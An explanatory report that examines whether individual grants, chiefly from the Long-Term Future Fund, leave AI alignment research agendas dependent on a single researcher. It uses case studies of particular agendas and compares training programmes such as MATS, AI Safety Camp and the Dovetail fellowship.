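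The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said in 2020 that they evaluated past work in detail when someone applied for renewal. Gleave added that the standard for renewal tended to be higher than for a first grant. The fund was willing to try things that would probably fail, but it did not want to pay again for something that was clearly not working. Steiner proposed training programmes of two to five years at research organisations. He called them "a negative for the research output" of the people who would run them, and wanted funders to pay specifically for running them.

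None of the managers said that teaching would count against an applicant or that a good handover would not help. They had no formal list of results a grantee had to produce, although they had sometimes noted informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea. It is therefore an inference that someone who spent half a year preparing a successor would have found it harder to get their grant renewed. That inference seems fair for a researcher with a six-month stipend, who would have little else to show at the end.

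There is also some evidence that the managers valued helping other people. Zhang and colleagues explain that Habryka supported a grant for websites and other shared infrastructure partly because he had heard that many people benefited from the team's support, much of which was hard to see from outside. But helping people was that grant's purpose, and the managers did not have to weigh this help against missing research results.

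The claim is weakest for documentation, since newcomers usually had to write in public to win a grant. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth says a central part of the job is explaining one's ideas, and where they came from, to people who start from different assumptions. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for documentation separately, giving Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to work with outside writers who would turn finished research on steering language models into papers for an academic audience. The fund's managers liked the idea partly because it might take little of the senior researchers' time.

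A successor may need to know things that aren't needed to convince a funder, such as which attempts failed, which results the founder no longer trusts, and what to try next. Grantees have less reason to write these down, particularly if they expect to continue the work themselves.

### No institution has to appoint a successor

An employee who leaves a company or an institute usually leaves behind a vacancy, the money for their salary, and a manager who wanted the work done. There may be none of these when an independent researcher stops. The nearest equivalents are the funder and whichever organisation handles the researcher's paperwork.

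The funder may not notice for some time. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one of the managers put the fund's capacity at around 1.5 full-time equivalents for some 250 grants a year. Assuming 230 working days in a year, that is less than a day and a half per grant, including time spent on the applications they turned down. Gleave had already said in 2020 that the fund lacked the capacity to work more closely with grantees. He wanted to do so for about 10% of applications, mainly where the fund provided a large part of an organisation's budget.

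Fund managers who knew a grantee's work could also leave. Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers generally worked on it three to ten hours a week. Five permanent managers had left since she joined, mostly to focus on other work. A researcher applying for a third grant might have found nobody at the fund who had read the first application, let alone anyone who would look for the researcher's successor.

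An organisation that handles a researcher's grant has even less reason to look for a successor. Some organisations go further than a fiscal sponsor and formally employ the researcher, as a board member of one such "virtual institute", IGDORE, explained in the 2020 discussion. But nothing suggests that such an employer would continue the research after the researcher left.

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, its managers transferred almost all pending applications to Lightcone Commons, provided that the applicants had agreed, so they did not have to apply again. This protected people who were waiting for money, but an agenda whose only researcher had already left would have had no applicant among them.

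All this makes the premise almost certainly true of individual grants. The comparison with employers is the weak point, because an institute that loses a researcher can fill the vacancy with someone who works on something else, and often has good reasons to. It may have to appoint a new head of department, but it has no general duty to continue a particular agenda.

### What else could explain the dependence

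Even if all four premises are true, they show only that individual grants do little to produce a successor. To conclude that the grants cause the dependence, we have to assume that some other way of paying for the same work would have produced a successor. There are four reasons to doubt that assumption.

**Employers may have passed over the agenda already.** Hobbhahn noticed an apparent paradox in independent research. Institutions often want to hire anyone who can construct a good agenda, and people who can't are unlikely to do well alone. His exceptions include researchers whose agenda is not a priority anywhere, and he gives Wentworth as an example. An agenda that no employer wants has few potential successors even before a funder supports it, so the dependence could be a selection effect, caused by who receives individual grants rather than by the grants themselves.

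Funders may have strengthened this effect. Gleave would consider paying for long-term independent work only if there was a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He disagreed with some other managers, who worried more about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' own doubts about alignment to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

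Temperament may matter as well. Wentworth tells prospective researchers that they will have to set their own agenda, and that the right sort of person will see this as a big advantage. People attracted by that may not want to manage others, whoever pays them.

Selection cannot explain every case. In 2020 there were too few jobs and doctoral places for the people who wanted them, and Gleave saw extremely talented applicants rejected when he was sure they would have got in a few years earlier. Many of these applicants could have worked on agendas that employers liked. Selection better explains the people who stayed independent for years, and their agendas are the most likely to depend on one person.

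**The field was young.** Gleave estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still mentoring new people properly. At those rates, an organisation doubles in size in about two and a half to seven years. Wentworth, replying to Steiner, thought the more basic limit was that organisations did not understand alignment well enough to divide it into pieces people could work on in parallel, and that nobody could write a textbook without knowing what should go in it. Even an alignment researcher with a generous employer might therefore have found nobody ready to take over.

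The fund had similar difficulty finding a chair. In 2023 Zhang, one of its managers, listed deep technical knowledge, particularly of alignment, among the most valuable qualities in a candidate. He thought he would be only an okay fit, partly because his technical understanding was not deep enough. The fund had to search for someone even though it had a vacancy it wanted to fill, which most agendas do not have.

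But the field is no longer so short of people. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS mentoring programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra said universities had plenty of students interested in safety. If the field's youth was the main problem, agendas that have existed since the early 2020s should be starting to find second leaders, including those still on individual grants. This would be gradual, because most of the new arrivals need several years of experience before they can lead an agenda.

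Some of the knowledge may be hard to pass on because it is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working with someone and nobody has fully written it down. Wentworth acknowledges that a researcher's strategy will inevitably rely largely on informal arguments and intuitions. He recommends explaining where they came from, but a reader may still not be able to use them on a new problem.

Tacit knowledge makes it more important to fund someone to learn from the founder, so it partly supports the case against individual grants. It is an alternative explanation for the dependence only if a capable person could work with the founder for years and still be unable to lead the agenda. That may be true of a few unusually original theorists, but nobody could find out from a series of one-person grants, because there would be no apprentice to observe.

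**Other researchers may think the agenda is a bad idea.** A field can learn from an agenda and then sensibly leave it. One person who replied to Steiner thought the AI safety community had put a lot of early effort into decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), and that the subject had since become less fashionable. If researchers left because they stopped believing in the approach, funding more trainees would have produced more people who later changed subject.

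The easiest way to investigate this would be to ask people who understand an agenda but do not work on it whether they would take a three-year salaried post on it at their current pay. If most said no, the agenda's prospects would look like a more important cause of the dependence than the grants. If several said yes and no such post existed, lack of funding would be a much better explanation.

### Whether grants create, prolong or reveal the dependence

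The claim that grants cause the dependence could mean three things. The strongest version is that grants create it, because other people could have led the agenda, or would have learned to, if the founder had not been the only person paid. A weaker version is that grants prolong it. The agenda would have started with one person anyway, but a series of small grants let it stay that way when it might otherwise have found a team or ended. The weakest version is that grants only reveal a dependence that would exist under any funding. An employer can keep a programme's name and staff after its founder leaves, which makes the loss harder to see than when an independent researcher leaves.

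The table shows what one would expect to find in each case.

| Claim | Before the first individual grant | After several years of team funding | Similar agendas at institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants create dependence | Others can lead, or are learning to | Others can lead | Usually outlast their leaders |
| Grants prolong dependence | Only the founder can lead | Others can lead | Usually outlast their leaders |
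| Grants reveal dependence | Only the founder can lead | Still only the founder | Usually stop when their leaders go |

The first column is a problem for the strongest claim, that grants create dependence. Wentworth and Byrnes both started their research before anyone paid them for it, so their agendas began with one person and no grant. Someone who holds this view could reply that nearly all research begins this way, and that what matters is whether a job would have given them colleagues early on. That is reasonable, but it comes close to the claim that grants prolong dependence.

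Following one agenda as it moves from individual to team funding would help test whether individual grants cause the dependence, because the subject and founder stay the same. But team funding often comes after an agenda has attracted collaborators. If a second person could already explain the next problem and choose between approaches, that ability did not come from the new funding. Researchers would need to find out who could do this before the funding changed, then wait long enough for new staff to learn.

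One could also compare similar work with different funding. Independent researchers and Anthropic published research on sparse autoencoders at around the same time. A senior figure in technical AI safety told Zhang that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on it, while the independent work did not. Zhang found this plausible but was not fully convinced. If the senior figure is right, an employer can help an agenda spread by paying for stronger results, even if it never trains a successor. None of the four premises covers that. However, Anthropic was also much better known, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of funding.

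The Long-Term Future Fund's records could provide a third test. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5, with zero meaning no impact. Someone with access to those scores could compare researchers who narrowly got a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whose agendas had other contributors five years later. The period after FTX collapsed would be particularly useful, because the fund raised its bar and turned down people it would have accepted a few months before. But the comparison would mainly show what happens with and without a grant, not what would have happened if the same people had held university posts. There might also be too few cases, because few of the fund's grants went to agendas that lasted for years.

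Departures from institutions are the best evidence on whether grants only reveal the dependence rather than cause it. In a current case, Geoffrey Irving, a research director at the UK's AI Security Institute since 2024, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to do alignment research. Unlike an independent researcher, he leaves behind an institution with its own staff and budget. If the lines of work he directed continue there under someone else, that would count against the view that funding makes no difference. If they stop, the case would be harder to interpret, because Irving may continue them at the nonprofit and some of his colleagues may go with him.

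## What happened to agendas that began on individual grants

An agenda can pass to someone new only if, when its leader leaves, there is already a written list of open problems, a person who knows how to work on them, and a paid position for that person.

The list is the easiest of these to produce and the least useful on its own. A founder can write one in a few weeks, and someone who already knew the work could probably reconstruct it. Know-how takes much longer to acquire, and it comes in degrees. A collaborator may be able to check the founder's arguments, or solve a problem the founder has set, without being able to choose the next problem, as a successor must. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether anyone else can do this, because the founder chooses most of the problems for as long as they stay.

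A successor needs a position that lasts for years and is available at the right time. A trained collaborator who took a job elsewhere a year before the founder left may not come back. The successor also has to prefer the founder's agenda to their own, and many people go into independent research to pursue their own ideas.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's agenda rests on the conjecture that the structure of the world leads different minds to the same concepts. Take a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. A thermometer in either half gives the temperature of the whole, and once you know the temperature, studying one half tells you almost nothing more about the other. Wentworth and David Lorell call a variable with these two properties a natural latent. Written out, Λ is a natural latent of two observations X₁ and X₂ if

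P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

and if either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In practice, both conditions hold only approximately. If AI systems form the same latents as people do, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside a system and use them to redirect its goals.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $35,000 for Wentworth to develop tools for testing the conjecture. Four of the six fund managers gave his application the highest possible score. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports a further $50,000 for six months of general research. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the second application, thought Wentworth had enough experience to do good work without a fixed project. The managers recommended this application to a private funder because such open-ended research might fall outside what their charity could fund.

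The same round included $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Oliver Habryka knew little about Eziz but was keen for more people to work with Wentworth. This is an exception to the argument that individual grants pay for nobody who could learn the work, since the fund did sometimes support a learner through a second grant alongside the founder's. The apprenticeship does not seem to have produced a successor, since the Shallow Reviews for 2024 and 2025 do not name Eziz under natural abstractions. Nine months may have been too short. The apprenticeship was also meant to teach the general skill of solving problems that nobody yet understands, so Eziz could have learned a lot and then applied it to something else.

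Lorell became Wentworth's lasting collaborator. Arb Research's collection of 2025 outputs includes a paper by the two of them on natural latents, and they have also written a proposal for the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. Sam Eisenstat has meanwhile developed condensation, a separate theory of concepts that addresses the agenda's central question, and Abram Demski has written about it.

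Wentworth's agenda made the most progress on know-how, since Lorell probably understands the approach well enough to continue it. It is less clear who would pay him to. The agenda depended less on Wentworth in 2024 than in 2021, even though EA Funds was still the only funder listed. This suggests that individual grants alone do not keep an agenda tied to one person. But Eisenstat and the others may have had support from elsewhere, in which case Wentworth's grants neither helped them join nor prevented them from joining.

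### Brain-like AGI safety

Steven Byrnes expects that someone will eventually work out, or reinvent, the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and that AI built on it will be more powerful than language models. Such a system would learn from a reward function, the part of its code that scores what happens as good or bad. Researchers usually find a reward function by trying something obvious and fixing whatever goes wrong, which would be dangerous with a system that could outwit them. Byrnes wants them to have a literature to consult before anyone builds such a system, and he intends his work on social instincts to be part of it.

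Byrnes was a physicist in Boston when he announced his first grant, which paid for one year of full-time research. The money came from Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and from a donor lottery run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them allocates the total. The Astera Institute has paid for his work since August 2022, according to Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (2025).

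Byrnes has done more than most founders to write his agenda down. His introduction to the subject runs to 15 posts. In 2025 he turned it into a 200-page PDF for people who wanted to cite it but couldn't cite blog posts. He also published a glossary of the terms he had started using that year, and part of his neuroscience to-do list for readers who wanted to take something on. He ended the year with a post arguing that reward function design should become its own field. These habits suit his funder, Astera, which won't pay for journal publication and wants other scientists to be able to build on the work it funds.

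Seth Herd, whom Byrnes calls a coworker, comes closest to having the know-how. In 2025, Herd found a critical mistake in Byrnes's draft about human social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote the whole thing. Finding a mistake like that takes a good understanding of the argument. But most of Herd's own 2025 pieces are about systems built on language models, such as what happens when they gain long-term memory. Byrnes guesses that language models will plateau before they reach general intelligence, though he admitted at the end of 2025 that they had not plateaued yet. Anyone who took over from him would need to be willing to spend years on a different kind of AI, while most people in the field work on language models.

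The state of the research also makes a handover harder. Byrnes has two broad plans for aligning a brain-like system. In one, developers at some point in training give the system desires they approve of, then hope those desires survive as it keeps learning. In the other, they put something like human social instincts into its reward function. He thinks both plans have severe problems that may have no solution. He found neuroscience, his main subject in 2024, much easier than applying it to alignment, and compared his work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. A successor would inherit some clearly stated open questions, but would also have to decide whether either plan is worth continuing.

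Byrnes (2026) published his latest annual review on 4 December 2026, again under the title *My AGI safety research*. He describes the threat he is working on as the one he was blogging about in 2019, in a section he copied from the previous year's review with minor updates. His agenda has lasted through an unpaid start, a one-year grant and a long period at an institute, and it still depends on him about as much as it did when he began.

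This is only weak evidence that funding makes no difference. Astera gave Byrnes security, which a short grant doesn't, but there is little sign that it paid for anyone to learn to lead his agenda. It probably could have afforded to, since it has committed more than $1 billion to brain-inspired AI research under Dileep George, its head of AI. George's team is trying to build roughly the kind of AI Byrnes worries about, although the institute wants the result to be safe and aligned. Some of the team's researchers could learn much of the neuroscience a successor to Byrnes would need, but they would still have to decide that working out the reward function was a better use of their time than building the system.

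### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. Much of the work concerns infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a range of hypotheses, and its guarantees usually assume that one of them is true. The real world is too complicated for that. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold a whole set *C* of probability distributions without deciding between them, and prepare for the worst. In the simplest case it picks the policy π that achieves

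max over π of ( min over μ in *C* of E[U | μ, π] ),

where μ is one of the distributions and U is how well things turn out for the agent. The agent can then have a guarantee about its performance even if it knows only some facts about its environment and has no complete description of it.

Kosoy's two-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund had probably ended by 2025, when EA Funds was no longer among her listed funders. The four institutions listed then included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which doesn't fund individuals, so some of the newer money has probably reached the agenda through an organisation. The number of people working on the agenda stayed at about three.

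People other than Kosoy are doing some of the difficult work on the agenda. Alexander Appel wrote a paper with her on regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than it could have done with the best policy. Marcus Ogren wrote up a new version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, the part of the theory about agents that are themselves physical. Brittany Gelb separately explained why Bayesianism is inadequate for alignment and what infra-Bayesianism is supposed to add. So someone other than Kosoy has now explained at least the motivation for a large part of the agenda, which is more than Habryka could find when he evaluated Kosoy's grant.

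Kosoy's agenda has written problems, some colleagues with know-how, and probably paid positions for one or two of them. It is much harder to judge from outside whether any of them could decide where the theory should go next. The agenda looks somewhat less dependent on her than it did when the fund made its grant. The change of funders does not obviously explain this, since the group was no smaller when EA Funds was still a funder. More funders may not have meant more money, because four partial grants can easily add up to only two or three salaries.

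Byrnes and Kosoy are the most useful cases for separating the effect of the grants from the effect of the subject. Both moved from individual grants to institutional funders, and neither agenda grew much afterwards. Byrnes's agenda requires neuroscience and reinforcement learning, Kosoy's requires advanced mathematics, and working on either means accepting an unusual view of what alignment research should be about. Few people have the right background, and fewer still also agree with the founder, which would limit the number of successors however the work was funded. Perhaps neither founder wanted a larger group, or their funders offered only enough to keep the existing one going. Asking both founders whether they ever advertised a position, and who applied, could help distinguish these explanations.

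### Developmental interpretability and Timaeus

Developmental interpretability took a different course, and it started with more people. Its researchers look for moments during training when a neural network reorganises itself, on the theory that dangerous capabilities or deceptive habits may first take shape then. They rely on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe in Japan before anyone applied it to AI safety. A central formula is

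F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, L is the model's average error on them, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. A Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low F. With few examples it may prefer a simple solution that makes more errors, then switch to a more complex and accurate one as *n* grows. The agenda's researchers look for changes like this in real networks by estimating λ as training goes on.

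By late 2023 the agenda had several leaders, funding from Manifund and its own organisation, Timaeus, which could hire people. In 2025, people other than the founders, including Liam Carroll, Einar Urdshals and Zhongtian Chen, were first authors on several of the papers. The work had also spread to neighbouring subjects. Two of the founders, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, are also listed under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

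Timaeus comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Its researchers have a published body of theory to start from, colleagues who can lead papers, and salaried jobs. The agenda had several leaders before its recent growth, so it is not clear evidence that founding an organisation ends dependence on one person. The organisation may have helped the agenda keep several leaders.

Funding sources do not explain the difference between Timaeus and Kosoy's agenda very well, since EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported both in 2024. The amounts and the restrictions on spending may have differed, but the nature of the research probably mattered too. A junior researcher at Timaeus can train a small network, estimate its learning coefficient and publish something useful without first having a view about the whole theory. Newcomers to Kosoy's agenda have to learn a good deal of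 new mathematics before they can contribute. An organisation gains more from hiring when its work divides into pieces that new researchers can take on early.

### Grantees who changed subject or left

Alex Turner stayed in alignment research but left the agendas his grants had funded. In spring 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 to formalise the problem of side effects, which is how to stop an AI system from making unwanted changes to the world while it does a task. By 2023 he had moved on to shard theory, his approach to how training shapes values. By 2025 he was working at Google DeepMind, where his research included steering the company's Gemini models by adjusting their internal activity.

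These were largely Turner's own ideas, but they don't form one agenda. In 2025, Arb Research gave side effects no heading of their own and listed shard theory only as a cross-reference under research on the characters of language models. Defined narrowly, Turner's agenda could be said to have ended twice, first with side effects and then with shard theory. His job at DeepMind met the need for a paid position and gave him colleagues, but by then he had moved on from both subjects. There is little sign that DeepMind wanted anyone to take over either one, and it had no particular reason to.

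Some of Turner's other ideas did well without him. While he was still on grants, he worked on steering language models with Monte MacDiarmid and Lisa Thiergart. This means finding a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to, say, flattery, then adding or subtracting it to change the output. In 2025 a dozen researchers, not including Turner, were listed as working on steering, with funding from Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. The technique is much easier to adopt than a theory of how values form, because anyone with access to a model's internals can try it in an afternoon and see whether it works.

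Something similar happened to Turner's 2025 suggestion that text about misaligned AI might teach models trained on it to misbehave. Tice and colleagues tested the idea in experiments on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text. This did not require a successor to Turner, because he had put the idea in a form that another team could test with its own methods and money, whether or not it shared his other views.

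Adam Shimi finished a doctorate on distributed computing in 2020 and received $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent research. He planned to work on an existing problem, formalising goal-directedness (what it takes for a system to count as pursuing a goal), and to continue summarising other people's research so that more readers could follow it. The fund manager Adam Gleave had especially liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted, but thought the attempt could expose hidden assumptions.

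Gleave thought it was hard to be productive alone, but he was less worried about Shimi, partly because Hubinger, then at MIRI, was mentoring him for about an hour a week. That is roughly 50 hours a year, more than many grantees had but very little compared with a doctorate. The grant was also meant to be temporary. Shimi wanted a job at an organisation but had struggled to find one during the pandemic. He received another $17,355 at the end of 2021, when money was tight, and later went to work at Conjecture, an AI company in London.

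We can therefore learn little about agendas that depend on one person from his departure from grant funding. Several researchers had been interested in goal-directedness before him, and his review made it easier for someone else to start. The subject's problems had been written down, and some people knew something about it. There was no continuing position for work on it, and the fund had not tried to create one.

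Richard Möhn's case shows more clearly that individual grants don't always go to people building their own agendas. Möhn, who wrote *I'm leaving AI alignment*, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano funded nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020, nearly all of it on Christiano's own agenda. The central idea of that agenda was iterated amplification, a way of supervising AI systems too capable for a person to check unaided. A person answers a difficult question by breaking it into parts and giving these to copies of an AI assistant. Researchers then train a better assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process.

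Möhn first wrote a program in which a person could answer questions by passing parts of them to others. He then listed 23 possible research projects and chose one about what happens to amplification when the supervisor makes mistakes. He adapted existing code and ran experiments. When the money ended, the Long-Term Future Fund and another effective altruism fund turned him down, and he left in March 2020 to look for work in software.

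Möhn had a list of problems, most of it his own work, and a paid position for a while, but he lacked the know-how. His highest degree was a bachelor's in computer science, and he spent several months of the funding studying mathematics and machine learning by himself. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from other alignment researchers, and did not want to move for family reasons. He thought his biggest strategic mistake had been to aim for results and a job from the start, when two years of studying the basics would have made him faster later. Jumping between unrelated projects had not helped either.

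A founder can evidently use an individual grant to bring someone else into an agenda, which a succession would require. But a salary of about $5,000 a month did not make up for the missing training. Christiano's agenda lost an extra contributor when Möhn left, but it kept its direction. Möhn went on to coordinate applications for an AI safety training camp the following winter.

### The early grantees as a group

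Agendas still active in 2026 are easy to find and follow, which makes them a poor sample of what the grants produced. In the introduction to the 2023 *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. Someone who wanted to know how often grants lead to lasting work would need to start from a list of grantees.

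Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for two early rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. Most of the money was in the second. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), that round totaled $875,150 across 21 grantees, and the managers had reopened applications for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000.

Nuño Sempere ran a quick search for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged whether the grant had done about as well as one would have expected. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He did not contact most of them, because he wanted to see how much he could learn with little effort. He excluded five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, leaving 23. The last column of the table divides his totals by the number of grants.

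| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | about $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | about $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | about $48,000 |
| All evaluated grants | 23 | $803,650 | about $34,900 |

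Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with little information had also gone well, the share would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, perhaps because he was thinking of the share of money that went to those 11 grants, which was about 41%. He found this rate a little disappointing but thought it might be right for a fund that deliberately took risks.

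The six grants he could say least about were the largest on average, though with so few this may be a coincidence. He first took finding no results online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished, hard to find or difficult for an outsider to understand. The grantee may have learned a great deal from such work, and the funder may have been happy with it. But nobody else could continue it without talking to the grantee, so it fails the first requirement of succession even if the research was good.

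Sempere was not measuring succession, and some of the grants were not for research. He published two evaluations. One covered Robert Miles's videos, whose average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other covered Kocherga, a Moscow community centre for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, which had received $50,000. By its organiser's account, the grant kept Kocherga open until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online and was holding 8 to 12 events a week, along with some paid courses. The organiser had felt burnt out along the way. Kocherga could replace the fund's money with money from the people who came to it, but a researcher working on an unfinished theory of agency has nobody to charge.

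He kept the other evaluations private because a negative public review might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken one would be worse. That was considerate, but it means nobody can use his sample to count how many agendas ended when a grantee left. Readers also pointed out to him that the fund changed a lot after 2019, so a later group of grantees might have done better or worse.

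He observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to fare much better than those who had not. He suggested that people often pursue a direction without pay, show that they can do it, and only then get money. Wentworth and Byrnes both fit this pattern, which may help explain why agendas depend on one person. A fund that follows it will pick people who already know their agenda better than anyone else does, and anyone who hopes to take over from them may have to do the same unpaid work first.

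## How newcomers are trained outside universities

A doctoral student spends several years on a modest stipend learning the problems a senior researcher works on. Anyone who hopes to take over an independent researcher's agenda has to learn it another way. Since 2018, several programmes have begun teaching alignment research outside universities, and most last less than six months.

### What a doctoral student learns from a supervisor

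A new doctoral student usually starts on a problem that the supervisor suggests. The supervisor knows roughly how hard it is and what earlier students tried. Over the first year or two, the student learns the group's methods, often from older students and postdocs. The student then begins to propose problems, and the supervisor explains why most of them won't work or aren't worth the time. Students pick up much of the tacit knowledge in these conversations. Eventually the student can guess what the supervisor will say, and sometimes has good reasons to disagree.

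A thesis has to be the student's own work, but it usually extends the group's research. By the end, someone other than the supervisor has added to the agenda, written it up for readers outside the group and defended it in front of examiners.

Independent researchers can provide some of this. Most have more research problems than they could work on, and they can explain how they choose between them, share their notes on failed attempts and comment on drafts. But they can't award a degree, and the prospect of one gives a student stuck in the third year a reason to stay. They also have no older students to answer basic questions, so they have to answer all of them themselves. A researcher whose grant runs out in six months can't promise anyone four years of work.

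### MATS

MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers, many of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Redwood Research. It has had 631 alumni since its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22. MATS is offering the January 2027 cohort 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. In its analysis of that round, MATS describes three stages. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. The rest went through automatic scoring, and the best 600 or so could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked the people who had applied to them, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. For experimental work, the score in the second stage was

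0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills,

with mathematics making up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total. People who do well on this score are likely to be good at experiments on language models. MATS has a separate theory track, which would suit someone interested in an agenda like Kosoy's better.

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the fellow and the mentor develop a research direction together, and the fellow gradually becomes more independent. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one. A fellow with the longest extension would spend nearly 15 months in the programme and receive about $110,000 in stipends, almost three times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

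The MATS extension used to depend on individual grants. In spring 2024, when the extension lasted four months, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied. Each needed a mentor's endorsement and independent funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. These grants paid for some people to keep learning from a mentor, although the mentors were less involved than before. Alumni advised later scholars to plan for their mentor's absence. MATS provided research managers, who helped scholars plan their work and stick to the plan, but they could hardly replace the mentor's knowledge of the agenda.

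Some new MATS scholars set out to extend a former scholar's research without being in touch with that person. MATS estimated that an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. In a university group, an older student or the supervisor would probably have introduced them.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is much cheaper to run and demands less of its participants. Someone with a research idea applies to lead a project, and the organisers help improve the plan. Newcomers then apply to join the team, which works online for three months. The 2026 camp required project leads to work at least ten hours a week. An independent researcher can use the camp to find help with an agenda without first raising money to pay for it.

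AI Safety Camp has no shortage of volunteers. Its tenth camp, in 2025, had 405 applications for 32 projects. When it has had the money, it has offered stipends of $1,500 to project leads and $1,000 to team members who said they needed it. It had no money for stipends when it invited proposals for 2026.

When a camp ends, teams that want to continue have to find their own funding. The organisers list 11 projects that later received grants, worth about $1.4 million in total. Nearly two-thirds of the money went to two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI and one on whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe. Some agendas return to the camp with a new team. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen told potential donors that a longer financial runway would be especially valuable for these agendas.

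### Dovetail and paid assistants

Of these programmes, the Dovetail fellowship most resembles a supervisor with students. Alex Altair runs it to get help with his own agenda in agent foundations, the mathematics of agency. He first led a project at AI Safety Camp, then started the fellowship in late 2024 with his $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund allowed him to keep the whole sum as salary, but he used it mainly to pay other people.

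Altair writes in his *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that 14 people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, who joined someone who had been working with him since the camp. He paid them $25 an hour, and by mid-February 2025 the four had worked about 1,000 hours in total, or about 250 hours each. A doctoral student working 1,800 hours a year would reach 250 hours in about seven weeks.

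Altair found that the fellows needed most of the three months to get up to speed, as his team at the camp had, and he extended the fellowship by four months. By then they had written four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers. He thought short programmes mostly produce papers when the work is experimental, or when the leader has enough research behind them to hand out smaller projects, like a professor who already runs a lab.

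Each of the four fellows had a different project because Altair let them follow their interests. They collaborated less as a result, and he could not keep up with the technical side of all four projects. He later thought some of them would have been equally happy with a shared project. He had also rejected applicants whose mathematics was too advanced for him to help them. That may have been fair to the applicants, but it could have excluded some of the people best able to lead the agenda later.

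By the following year he was willing to consider such people. Dovetail had a grant from ARIA for its 2025 fellowship, which offered ten weeks' work at a rate of £36,000 a year. Some fellows could then stay for a year. Applicants had up to three interviews and received £200 to write a detailed proposal. The fellows finished at different times, and Dovetail scheduled separate talks for them in early 2026. Two of the first five talks were about how agents model the world, so at least some of the projects now overlapped.

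The 2025 fellowship also had a second leader, Alfred Harwood. According to Dovetail's *Contributors*, Harwood has a doctorate in physics and became interested in agent foundations when he took part in AI Safety Camp in January 2024. He was probably the fellow who had worked with Altair since then. About 20 months after the camp, he was interviewing applicants and leading the group with Altair. He is the clearest example of someone who became an agenda's second leader through a short programme and then paid work with the founder. It also helped that Altair wanted the group to be defined by its agenda rather than by particular people, and had written a wiki to explain that agenda.

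A researcher can also hire an assistant without running a programme. Altair did this with his own money before his grant arrived. At $25 an hour, 2,000 hours of help a year would cost $50,000. The researcher can choose someone specifically to learn their agenda, and the assistant can stay for as long as there is money. Aysajan Eziz's nine months with John Wentworth were close to this arrangement. But an assistant has no cohort to learn with, and if the assistant leaves, the researcher has to start again.

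| | Length | Pay | Places | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Usually 3 to 6 years | Stipend, often with tuition | A few per supervisor | A degree, then often a job elsewhere |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, housing and meals | About 120 in summer 2026 | Most applicants get a 6–12 month extension |
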